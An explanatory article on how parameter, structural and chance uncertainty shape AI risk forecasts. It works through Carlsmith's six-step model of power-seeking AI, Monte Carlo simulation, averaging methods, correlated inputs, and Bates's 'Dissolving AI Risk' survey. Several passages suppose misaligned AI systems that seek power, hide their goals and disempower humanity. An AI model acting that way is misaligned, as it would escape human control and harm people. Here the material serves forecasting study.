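# Parameter uncertainty in AI forecasting: how uncertain inputs and model structure shape the spread of predictions

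## Forecasting models, their inputs and the kinds of uncertainty

Quantitative forecasts in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) risk usually give either the probability that a catastrophe happens by some date, such as 5% by 2070, or a date by which AI systems will have some capability, such as doing all of a company's programming. Forecasters call the dates for capabilities "timelines".

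Some of these numbers come directly from people's judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These milestones sound similar, but the answers are 69 years apart, so readers need to know exactly which milestone a forecaster means before they dispute the date.

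Other numbers come out of a model, meaning a set of inputs, or parameters, and a rule for combining them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers a very small model for estimating when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first input is how much AI already speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's middle estimate is 2x, a gain of 1 over working without AI. The second is how long that gain takes to double, which he puts at five months. The third is the speed-up at which the Automated Coder has arrived, 20x, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the model gives May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, it gives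 November 2027. People disagree about the inputs and about whether steady doubling is the right rule at all.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built a probability model that later writers have reused, including one who filled in its steps with survey answers. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and his report covers only the danger that AI systems whose goals have gone wrong take power from people and keep it. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (science, strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. He estimates the probability that this danger leads to an existential catastrophe, roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070.

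On his account, that requires six things to come true. Each probability in the table is conditional on every step above it having happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's 2021 probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
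| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 40% at step five of the table is far higher than his overall probability that AI disempowers humanity, because it applies only if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and people have failed to heed earlier warnings. Step one is in effect a timeline forecast. Carlsmith based the 65% on his own view of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's investigations and expert opinion, and he invited readers with different timelines to substitute their own number.

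A model like this one is conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe requires every step and the probabilities therefore multiply. In a disjunctive model, any one of several paths is enough. Carlsmith knew that his six steps leave out some paths. For instance, a system might do harm without meeting his definition, or someone might build one out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He therefore called the product a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI alone, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two.

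Carlsmith has since become more pessimistic. In a note of May 2022 he put the overall probability above 10%, but he did not revise the six inputs, so a reader cannot tell which of them changed. Doubling step three to 80% would give 10.3%. Raising step three to 55% and step five to 60% would give 10.6%, but would reflect quite different beliefs about the world. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic*, written when he left for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith (2025) wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys the entire future of the human species. That statement has no 2070 deadline and is not calculated from the six steps, so it shows the direction of his thinking better than the size of any change.

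### Parameters, structure and chance

A forecaster can be unsure in three ways, and a coin toss shows the difference between them. Suppose a stranger offers a gambler a bet that the gambler loses if the coin lands heads.

If the coin is fair and the gambler knows it, all the remaining uncertainty is chance. The probability of losing is 50%, and studying the coin further will not improve the gambler's prediction.

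Now suppose the coin is bent so that it lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the gambler has no idea which. The sensible probability of heads on a single toss is still 50%, but now a hundred practice tosses would almost certainly show which way the coin is bent. This is parameter uncertainty. The gambler does not know the right value of an input, but evidence can narrow it down.

Finally, suppose the coin is fair again but the stranger mumbled the rules. The gambler might lose if a single toss is heads, if any of three tosses is heads, or only if all three are. The input, the probability of heads, is 50% in each case, but the probability of losing is 50%, 87.5% or 12.5% respectively. This is structural uncertainty, or uncertainty about which inputs belong in the model and how they combine. Practice tosses do not reduce it, because they only give information about the coin.

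All three kinds of uncertainty occur in AI forecasting, and parameter uncertainty can be very large. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, discusses the AI Futures Project's full model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). That model has 33 parameters, one of which governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate. Changing this one parameter can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

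The same note also illustrates structural disagreement, since its author responded by building a different model with 8 parameters. Better estimates of the 33 parameters would not settle whether 8 would have been enough. The author grants that a more complex model can be more accurate, but adds that it can also be more sensitive to its assumptions and more prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in past data that will not recur.

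Chance can spread a forecast even when every parameter is fixed, though it gets less attention. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) analyzes a model in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, until growth runs away. If progress consists of many small ideas, the runaway point falls close to 16.65 months from the start. If it consists of a few large ones, the date depends on when those happen to come, so the possible dates spread out, with a long tail of late dates and a 14–20% chance of reaching the runaway point within a year. These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of actual AI development, but the mechanism would apply to any field that depends on rare breakthroughs.

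Real inputs tend to mix these kinds of uncertainty. Carlsmith's step four depends partly on chance, such as whether a frightening but survivable accident happens early enough to make governments act. Step three depends mostly on a fact about engineering that nobody knows yet, and his 40% measures his confidence in that step. Such a probability can itself be uncertain, in the sense that more evidence, or even more thought, would change it. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate of the total varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind.

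### Running a model on ranges

To represent parameter uncertainty in a model, a forecaster replaces each single input value with a probability distribution, which assigns weights to the values the input might have. For step five, the distribution could put a quarter of the weight on 20%, half on 40% and a quarter on 60%. More often the weight spreads smoothly over a range, and forecasters summarise it with percentiles. A tenth of the weight lies below the 10th percentile and half below the 50th.

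Outputs can have distributions too. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each gave a distribution for when the Automated Coder will arrive, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
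| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts differ by about two years in the middle column, but by forty years at the 90th percentile.

The usual way to get from distributions over inputs to a distribution over outputs is Monte Carlo simulation, which takes four steps:

1. Choose a distribution for each input.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
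3. Run the model on those values and record the result.
4. Repeat the draw and the run, typically thousands of times, and collect the results.

In Carlsmith's model, one draw of the six probabilities might be 70%, 85%, 20%, 60%, 50% and 95%, which multiply to 3.4%. The next might be 60%, 75%, 65%, 80%, 60% and 98%, which multiply to 13.8%. After several thousand draws, the forecaster can count how many results fall below 1% or above 20%, for example. Carrying uncertainty from the inputs to the output in this way is called propagation.

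Carlsmith tried a rough version himself. When he put a low-end estimate into every step, the model gave about 1%, and with high-end estimates throughout it gave about 40%. Sampling from ranges narrowed the spread a bit, as expected, because separate random draws seldom all come out low or all high. He cautioned that the sampling missed certain correlations. If whatever makes step three likely also makes steps four and five likely, then high values belong together, and a simulation that draws each input separately will produce too few extreme results. A simulation also keeps the same structure from run to run unless the forecaster supplies several models and draws among them. Ten thousand runs of a conjunctive model can cover the range of inputs thoroughly without testing whether the model should be conjunctive.

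### Three averages

A simulation produces thousands of results, but most readers want one, and forecasters can choose it in more than one way. A simple example has three equally weighted results of 1%, 10% and 50%.

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, which here is 61% divided by 3, or 20.3%. If the weights differ, each value counts in proportion to its weight. The median is the middle value, 10%.

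The geometric mean of odds takes more steps to calculate. Converting each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), gives 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The natural logarithms of these odds are −4.60, −2.20 and 0, and their average is −2.26. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of 0.104, and dividing 0.104 by 1.104 gives a probability of 9.4%.

Changing one value at a time shows what each average responds to.

| Three results | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
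|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

Lowering the smallest value from 1% to 0.01% barely changes the arithmetic mean, which depends mostly on the large values. It cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than three quarters, because that mean depends on proportional changes, and this one is about a hundredfold. The median does not change.

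If a bag holds three coins that land heads 1%, 10% and 50% of the time, someone who repeatedly draws one at random, tosses it and puts it back will see heads on 20.3% of tosses in the long run, which is the arithmetic mean of the three probabilities. It is harder to say whether conflicting estimates of AI risk should be treated like these coins, and much of the argument over what wide uncertainty implies depends on the answer.

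### What a single best guess leaves out

Most published forecasts use one best guess per input, which makes them easy to check and dispute. Carlsmith offered his numbers mainly to make disagreement productive, and asked readers to treat them as tentative. But two people can both write 40% at step five when one would be astonished by any value outside 35–45% and the other would accept anything from 5% to 90%, and their estimates have the same effect on the product. Likewise, a final answer of 5% doesn't show whether ten equally likely sets of inputs each give 5%, or nine give 1% and one gives 41%, because the arithmetic mean is the same.

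A model run on best guesses does not always give a result in the middle of the simulated ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters expect this to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. One of their simple models gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes parameter uncertainty.

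## What happens when uncertain probabilities are multiplied

A made-up model shows how multiplying uncertain probabilities spreads out the results. As in Carlsmith's model, a catastrophe requires six steps. The forecaster thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. The inputs are independent at first, so learning the right value for one step gives no information about the others.

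Six steps with two possible values each give 64 equally likely combinations. The order of the factors doesn't affect a product, so the result depends only on how many steps take the high value. Clark University's teaching page *Random multiplicative processes* gives the number of combinations with *n* high steps out of *N* as *N*!/(*n*!(*N* − *n*)!). For four high steps out of six, there are 15 combinations.

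| Steps at 0.9 | Probability of catastrophe | Combinations out of 64 | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 1 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.22% | 6 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.66% | 15 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 1.97% | 20 | 13.2% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 15 | 29.7% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 6 | 35.6% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 1 | 17.8% |

About 66% of the combinations give a probability below 3%, and the median is about 2%. The arithmetic mean is higher, at 4.7%, because the 11% of combinations in the last two rows of the table contribute 53% of it. Two forecasters describing the same simulation could therefore report different results, one saying that the risk is probably below 3% and the other that it is 4.7%.

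Risk assessments of nuclear plants show a similar pattern. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) cite an earlier Commission paper which found that the mean in a typical probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) falls around the 70th to 80th percentile of the results. In the six-step model, the mean is higher than 66% of the results.

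### Why the results are skewed

The midpoint of 0.3 and 0.9 is 0.6. Raising one step's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the result by 1.5, but lowering it to 0.3 halves the result. If one of two steps goes up to 0.9 and the other goes down to 0.3, the result falls by a quarter, from 0.36 to 0.27. To make up fully for the low step, the other would need a probability of 1.2, which is impossible because probabilities can't exceed 1.

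Products are skewed even when their factors can exceed 1, so the ceiling at 1 is only part of the explanation. *Concentration Occurs on the Log-scale* (Koolen, 2023) describes a gambling game that starts with $1 and lasts 1,000 rounds. Each round has a 90% chance of multiplying the player's money by 1.1 and a 10% chance of multiplying it by 0.25. The average factor is 1.015, so the mean payoff after 1,000 rounds is about $3 million. Yet the player has only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of finishing with at least the original dollar, because almost all of the mean comes from a few enormous and very unlikely payoffs.

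Logarithms make the pattern easier to see, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. A step at 0.3 adds −1.20 to the sum and a step at 0.9 adds −0.11. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution, which is symmetrical, so products of many independent factors tend towards a lognormal distribution, meaning one whose logarithm is normally distributed. In the table, each result is three times the one above it, so the seven results are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and their weights are symmetrical. On an ordinary scale, the low results cluster near zero and the high ones form a long tail.

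In a lognormal distribution, the mean equals the median multiplied by *e* to the power σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the variable's logarithm. For the six steps, σ is about 1.35, so the multiplier is about 2.5 and the predicted mean is 4.9%. That is close to the true 4.7%, even with only six steps. The approximation breaks down in the upper tail, where it puts about 0.2% of its weight on probabilities above 100%.

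The skew also affects how many runs a simulation needs. Clark University explains that common results dominate a short simulation of a product, and the average settles only after the simulation has sampled enough rare ones. Twenty runs of the six-step model have a 73% chance of missing the 53.1% result, which contributes nearly 18% of the mean. Drouin and colleagues recommend increasing the number of runs until the standard error, the likely error in the simulated mean, becomes small or stops changing much. The standard error equals the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of runs. Here the standard deviation is 7.8 percentage points, so the standard error is about 0.8 points after 100 runs and 0.08 after 10,000.

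### Why independent uncertainty leaves the mean unchanged

The forecaster could have found the 4.7% without a simulation or a table by multiplying the means of the six inputs. Each mean is 0.6, and 0.6⁶ is about 4.7%. The mean of a product equals the product of the means whenever the inputs are independent, and the proof takes two steps.

Let the first step have probability *a*₁ with weight *w*₁, or *a*₂ with weight *w*₂. Let the second have probability *b*₁ with weight *v*₁, or *b*₂ with weight *v*₂. Because the inputs are independent, the weight of each pair of values is the product of their separate weights. The mean of the product is therefore

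*w*₁*v*₁*a*₁*b*₁ + *w*₁*v*₂*a*₁*b*₂ + *w*₂*v*₁*a*₂*b*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂*a*₂*b*₂

which factorises into

(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂)(*v*₁*b*₁ + *v*₂*b*₂).

The two brackets are the means of the two inputs. In the example, the four equally likely products are 0.09, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.81, and they average 0.36, or 0.6 × 0.6. If an input has more possible values, its bracket gets longer, but the factorising is the same. A third step can be added by treating the product of the first two as a single input and factorising again.

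Widening the input distributions around fixed means therefore cannot change the mean risk, but it can change the rest of the distribution a great deal. The table shows this for six steps whose mean probability stays at 0.6.

| Two possible values for each step | Mean result | Median result | Share of results below 3% | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 only | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 or 0.7 | 4.7% | 4.3% | 11% | 11.8% |
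| 0.4 or 0.8 | 4.7% | 3.3% | 34% | 26.2% |
| 0.3 or 0.9 | 4.7% | 2.0% | 66% | 53.1% |

Between the first row and the last, the median risk falls by more than half and the highest result rises more than tenfold, but the mean stays the same. Uncertainty can therefore seem to lower or raise the risk, depending on whether a reader looks only at the median or only at the highest result. Which number should guide a decision is a separate question.

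The mean risk stays the same only if the means of the inputs do, and in practice they often change. Suppose a forecaster starts from 0.6 and decides that each step could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The two possible values are then 0.4 and 0.9, which average 0.65, so the mean risk rises to 7.5% while the median stays at 4.7%. If a forecaster who was confident of 0.9 concedes that the value might be 0.3, the input's mean falls, and so does the mean risk.

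If the inputs to a conjunctive model are independent, a forecaster who wants only the mean of the output can get it by multiplying the mean inputs. Deng (2018) notes that risk analysts often find this in practice, where mean inputs give roughly the same answer as the average of a simulation that ignores correlation. Entering medians or most likely values instead will generally give a different answer.

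### When the inputs move together

Now suppose the six inputs are linked, so that they are either all high or all low. Each step still has an even chance of being 0.3 or 0.9, so the link isn't visible in any single step. But the probability of catastrophe can now take only its two extreme values, 0.07% and 53.1%, which are equally likely. The mean is 26.6%, nearly six times the mean without the link.

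For two steps, the effect has an exact formula:

mean of *XY* = (mean of *X*) × (mean of *Y*) + covariance of *X* and *Y*.

The covariance is the average product of the two inputs' deviations from their means. The formula comes from writing each input as its mean plus a deviation and multiplying out. The terms with only one deviation average to zero, which leaves the product of the means plus the covariance.

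In the example, each input is always 0.3 above or below its mean. If two inputs always move together, their covariance, which is the average product of their deviations, is 0.09, and the mean of the inputs' product rises from 0.36 to 0.45. If they always move in opposite directions, the covariance is −0.09 and the mean falls to 0.27. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

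The same formula applies to Carlsmith's numbers. He gave a 40% probability to both step three (safe systems are much harder to build) and step five (power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity). Suppose, for illustration, that each probability is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, and that they are high or low together. Their product then averages 20% instead of 16%, which raises the six-step total from 5.1% to 6.4%, even though each probability still averages 40%.

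With three or more steps, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the mean product. For example, three steps might each have a probability of 0.3 or 0.9, with both values equally likely. If the number of high steps is always odd, every pair is still uncorrelated, but the mean product is 0.243 instead of the 0.216 expected under full independence. If the number is always even, the mean product is 0.189.

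Uncorrelated inputs can still depend on each other in ways that change the result. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) say that risk analysts often underestimate the importance of this. Their example adds two uncorrelated numbers, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. Depending on how the numbers are linked, the chance that the sum is below 14 can be anything from zero to about 40%.

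Correlated inputs are a familiar problem in nuclear safety. Drouin and colleagues consider a system with two identical valves that fails only if both fail to open. Engineers estimate the failure probability of both valves from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one, it is too low for the other. The mean failure probability for one valve is 0.0015, and squaring it gives about 2.3 in a million for the system. Including the shared uncertainty raises this to 6 in a million, 2.7 times as much, and makes the variance (the square of the standard deviation) about 50 times as large.

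*How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) reports that this "state-of-knowledge correlation" (SOKC) usually makes very little difference to a nuclear plant's total risk. One reason is that the total adds up the risk from many routes to an accident, and the correlated inputs affect only some of them. Another is that data from the individual plant reduce the number of inputs that share an estimate. Neither reason applies well to a conjunctive model of AI catastrophe, which has a single route and few data on any of its steps.

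### Drawing linked inputs in a simulation

Linked inputs are easiest to draw when they are perfectly correlated. For the two valves, Drouin and colleagues have the simulation draw one failure probability in each run and use it for both. In the six-step model, a single coin toss would set all six inputs.

One way to link the steps partially is to give them a shared factor. At the start of each run, the simulation picks one of two background conditions with equal probability. In the bad condition, each step has a 75% chance of being set to 0.9 and a 25% chance of being set to 0.3. In the good condition, those chances are reversed. The simulation then draws the six steps separately. Over many runs, each step is still at 0.3 half the time and at 0.9 half the time, but any two steps have a correlation of 0.25.

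| How the six inputs are linked | Mean result | Share of results below 3% | Share of results at 53.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.7% | 66% | 1.6% |
| Shared factor, correlation 0.25 | 9.3% | 57% | 8.9% |
| All high or all low | 26.6% | 50% | 50% |

A fairly weak correlation thus doubles the mean. The forecaster can check the 9.3% by hand, because the steps are independent once the background condition is known. Their probabilities average 0.75 in the bad condition and 0.45 in the good one. Raising each to the sixth power gives 17.8% and 0.8%, which average 9.3%.

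A shared factor works best when it stands for something definite, such as whether AI abilities improve suddenly or gradually. Ferson and colleagues describe a more ambitious version in which analysts model the physical cause of the link and rewrite the linked inputs in terms of independent ones. The work grows quickly in their example, which assesses the risk that an exploding rocket booster at Cape Canaveral starts a wildfire. Analysts would have to model how the booster breaks into fragments, because a fragment's mass and surface area are related. Wind and humidity are probably related too, and analysts would need a meteorologist to model that link.

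Another method gives each input a separate distribution for every combination of values that earlier inputs might take. Even with only two possible values per step, fully describing six steps takes 63 probabilities (1 for the first step, 2 for the second, 4 for the third and so on up to 32). The shared factor in the table needed only one number, the 75%.

A copula does the job without naming a cause. It is a mathematical rule that joins separate distributions into a joint one while leaving each of them as it was. With the common Gaussian copula, the simulation proceeds as follows:

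1. Draw six correlated numbers from normal distributions.
2. Convert each number to its percentile, so that a number exactly in the middle becomes the 50th.
3. Read off the same percentile from the distribution of the matching input.

In the six-step model, a percentile below 50 gives an input of 0.3 and one above 50 gives an input of 0.9. Normal draws with a correlation of about 0.38 produce inputs with a correlation of 0.25. The forecaster must choose the copula as well as the correlation, because copulas with the same correlation can differ in how often extreme values occur together.

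A forecaster who doesn't know how the inputs are linked can still work out the limits on the mean risk. The mean of the six-step model is highest, at 26.6%, when all the inputs move together. It is lowest, at 1.97%, when every run has exactly three high steps and three low ones, which makes every result the same. It can't be lower because the geometric mean of the results (the average of their logarithms, converted back) is 1.97% however the inputs are linked, and the arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean. The forecaster's beliefs about each step taken separately are therefore compatible with any mean risk from about 2% to 26.6%.

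Ferson and colleagues recommend using limits of this kind rather than making an unjustified assumption of independence. They apply the limits to a pressure tank system, for which the standard calculation gives a 3.5 in 100,000 chance of a rupture each time the system is used. With no assumption about how failures in the system are linked, the chance ranges from 3 to 14 in 100,000.

### Links between facts and links between opinions

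Because Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, they already account for one kind of correlation, in which one step makes the next more likely. But he could still be wrong about several of them for the same reason. Drouin and colleagues similarly distinguish between a single event that disables several pumps at once and an error in the failure rate estimated for all the pumps. They warn that accounting for one does not account for the other.

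A simulation should use the forecaster's best estimate of how the true values of the inputs are correlated. Two inputs are correlated in this sense if learning the true value of one would change the forecaster's expectation for the other. For example, a forecaster who learned that AI systems are very good at hiding their goals might raise both the probability that people deploy dangerous ones and the probability that nobody can stop them afterwards.

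One person's estimates can also be correlated, so that someone who gives a high answer for one step tends to give high answers for the rest. Suppose a forecaster asks two people about the six-step model, and one answers 0.3 for every step while the other answers 0.9. If the simulation picks one of the two at random for each step separately, it reproduces the independent model, with a mean of 4.7%. If it picks one person at random and uses all six of that person's answers, the same survey data give a mean of 26.6%.

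Which procedure is better depends on why each person's answers agree with one another. The second person may know something that bears on every step, such as evidence that AI abilities will improve suddenly. Mixing the two sets of answers would then discard that information, and most runs would describe a world that neither person thinks likely. But the second person may just be gloomy, or tend to answer any question about probability with a high number. Keeping each person's answers together would then carry those habits into the forecast as if they were facts about AI.

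The true probabilities of the steps can be correlated even when people's estimates of them are not. If everyone surveyed answers 0.6 for every step, their answers show no correlation, but a fact none of them knows could still push all six true values up or down together.

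## The argument that uncertainty dissolves AI risk

In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, argued that people who worry about AI catastrophe overestimate the risk because they ignore parameter uncertainty. Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each step in a model like Carlsmith's, combined their answers at random, and found that about half of the combinations gave a risk below 3%. The method comes from a paper about extraterrestrial life, where it solves a puzzle, but the reason it works there doesn't apply to a catastrophe that can happen only once.

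### Why an empty galaxy is no surprise

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one should produce many civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that this looks like a paradox only because people put single best guesses into their models.

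Their simplest example multiplies nine factors to get the probability that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, independently of the others. The mean of each is 0.1, so a forecaster who uses the means gets 0.1⁹, or one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations on average, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

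When Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. But about 2% of the draws give more than a thousand civilisations, and these account for over a third of the average. Half of the draws give an expected number below about 9, and a quarter give less than 1. Someone with these beliefs about the nine factors should not be very surprised to find no other civilisations in the galaxy.

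Real calculations of this kind use the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how many years a civilisation stays detectable. Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of published estimates, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy. They built new estimates by picking a value for each factor at random from all the published values for that factor. One new estimate might combine an optimist's figure for habitable planets with a pessimist's figure for the origin of life.

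The synthetic estimates had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, and 30% of them were below 1. But 64% of the original estimates were above 100, and taking any one of those at face value would make an empty galaxy seem practically impossible. The 30% doesn't depend on a few unusual papers, since Sandberg and colleagues got an interval from 27% to 52% when they resampled the literature.

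These estimates are averages, so an estimate of 1 doesn't mean that the galaxy contains exactly one civilisation. If the expected number is *N*, the probability of an empty galaxy is about *e*⁻ᴺ, which is 37% when *N* is 1. Sandberg and colleagues found that averaging *e*⁻ᴺ over all the synthetic estimates gives nearly the same answer as counting the estimates below 1, so they used the simpler count.

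They also replaced the published values with their own judgement of current scientific knowledge. Their widest distribution was for the rate at which life begins, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean was still 27 million civilisations, but the median fell to 0.32, and the probability of fewer than one rose to 52%. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, uncertainty about the origin of life kept that probability at 41%.

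### From civilisations to catastrophe

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) applies the same method to AI. Bates wrote the essay for a competition run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that no longer exists. The fund wanted arguments that would change its mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The fund estimated a 15% chance that AGI, once invented, would get out of control and cause a catastrophe. According to Bates, it gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to make it change direction.

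Bates first needed a model with explicit steps and a probability for each. In *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates* (2022), Bates asked other readers for examples, and one sent a spreadsheet of estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers. The search produced eleven models, Carlsmith's and ten from reviews, which all used the same six steps with different probabilities.

Carlsmith's first step and 2070 deadline didn't fit the Future Fund's question, which assumes that AGI exists and sets no date for the catastrophe. Bates therefore ran a new survey, leaving out the first step and adding one to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose. The 42 respondents were readers of LessWrong, Astral Codex Ten and similar sites, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

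| Step, given that all the steps above it happen | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI, which does what people intend, is at first much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
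| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall probability when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The products are fairly close to the direct answers, which suggests that the six steps capture most of what the respondents had in mind. The groups disagree most about whether people could contain a misbehaving AGI. Putting the experts' 75.9% for this step into the first column raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over half of the way to 29.6%. Bates therefore overstates the step's effect in saying that it drives almost all of the difference in the totals.

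Bates acknowledges the survey's faults. Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, and only some assumed that nothing else would destroy humanity first. Respondents could not enter a range, although a few said that a single number misrepresented their view. Because odds are not defined for certainties, Bates also changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, so an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than an answer of 100%.

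### The simulated worlds

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one answer per step at random from all the answers to that step. The results had a geometric mean of odds of 1.6% and an arithmetic mean of 9.65%. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

The exact shares are less certain than the averages, and the essay supports no figure more precise than about half of simulations below 3% risk. In the essay's text, about 38% of simulations fall in the lowest band of risk and another 13% fall between that band and 3%, for a total of 51%. Readers who quoted its detailed results gave 33.2% for risks below 1%, 13.04% for risks between 3% and 7%, and 7.6% for risks above 35%. The 38% and the 33.2% don't match if both describe the lowest band, and the 13% may belong to a different band from the one given in the text.

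Bates attributes the low results to the skew in products of probabilities, which forecasters overlook when they assume that high and low guesses will cancel out. If four steps each have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, their product is about 1.3%, and a final step at 100% doesn't raise it.

On this basis, Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that the distribution deserves more attention than any average. Bates doesn't call the risk negligible, and would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation carried a 1.6% chance of death. Bates also warns that the same results could support pessimism, because anyone who learns that they don't live in a low-risk world should expect a risk well above the original average.

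Bates compared the inputs of simulations with a risk below 3% to those of simulations with a risk above 35% to see which steps separate safe worlds from dangerous ones. Incentives to build AGI hardly differed between the two groups. The most informative steps were whether people would avoid giving AGI a catastrophic task and whether a misaligned AGI could disempower humanity. Bates recommends more research on the disempowerment step, since a probability below about 50% there would be good evidence of a low-risk world.

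### How 18.7% became 1.6%

Bates presents 18.7% as the naive estimate and 1.6% as the estimate that accounts for uncertainty. Both use the geometric mean of odds, but at different stages. Bates got the first figure by averaging the answers to each of the six steps and then multiplying the averages, and the second by multiplying individual answers in a simulation and then averaging the products.

The order makes a large difference because the geometric mean of odds moves towards extreme answers at either end of the scale. Suppose one person gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99%, and a simulation mixes their answers at random.

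| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each step by the geometric mean of odds (76.8%), then multiply | 20.6% |
| Average each step by the arithmetic mean (54.5%), then multiply | 2.6% |
| Multiply first, then take the arithmetic mean of the results | 2.6% |
| Multiply first, then take the geometric mean of odds of the results | 0.1% |

The 99% estimate raises the geometric mean of odds within a single step, but most of the products are tiny, and the smallest ones lower the geometric mean across them. The arithmetic mean is the same whether one averages before or after multiplying the steps, because the simulation draws them independently.

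The survey shows the same pattern. A reader of the essay pointed out that the mean of the simulation should equal the product of the six arithmetic means. Bates multiplied them and got 9.74%, close to the simulated 9.65%, and attributed the small gap to questions some respondents had skipped. A forecaster who uses the arithmetic mean at both stages therefore sees almost no change when the simulation adds uncertainty. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% depends on the choice of average, which forecasters dispute.

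### The essay's own checks

Bates repeated the simulation with other inputs to check whether the result depended on the survey. One run used only the estimates of the 14 self-described experts. For another, Bates took the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, multiplied the odds of each step by 1.5, and treated the invention of AGI as certain. Bates chose that multiplier to match the Future Fund's overall estimate and admits that it has no theoretical justification.

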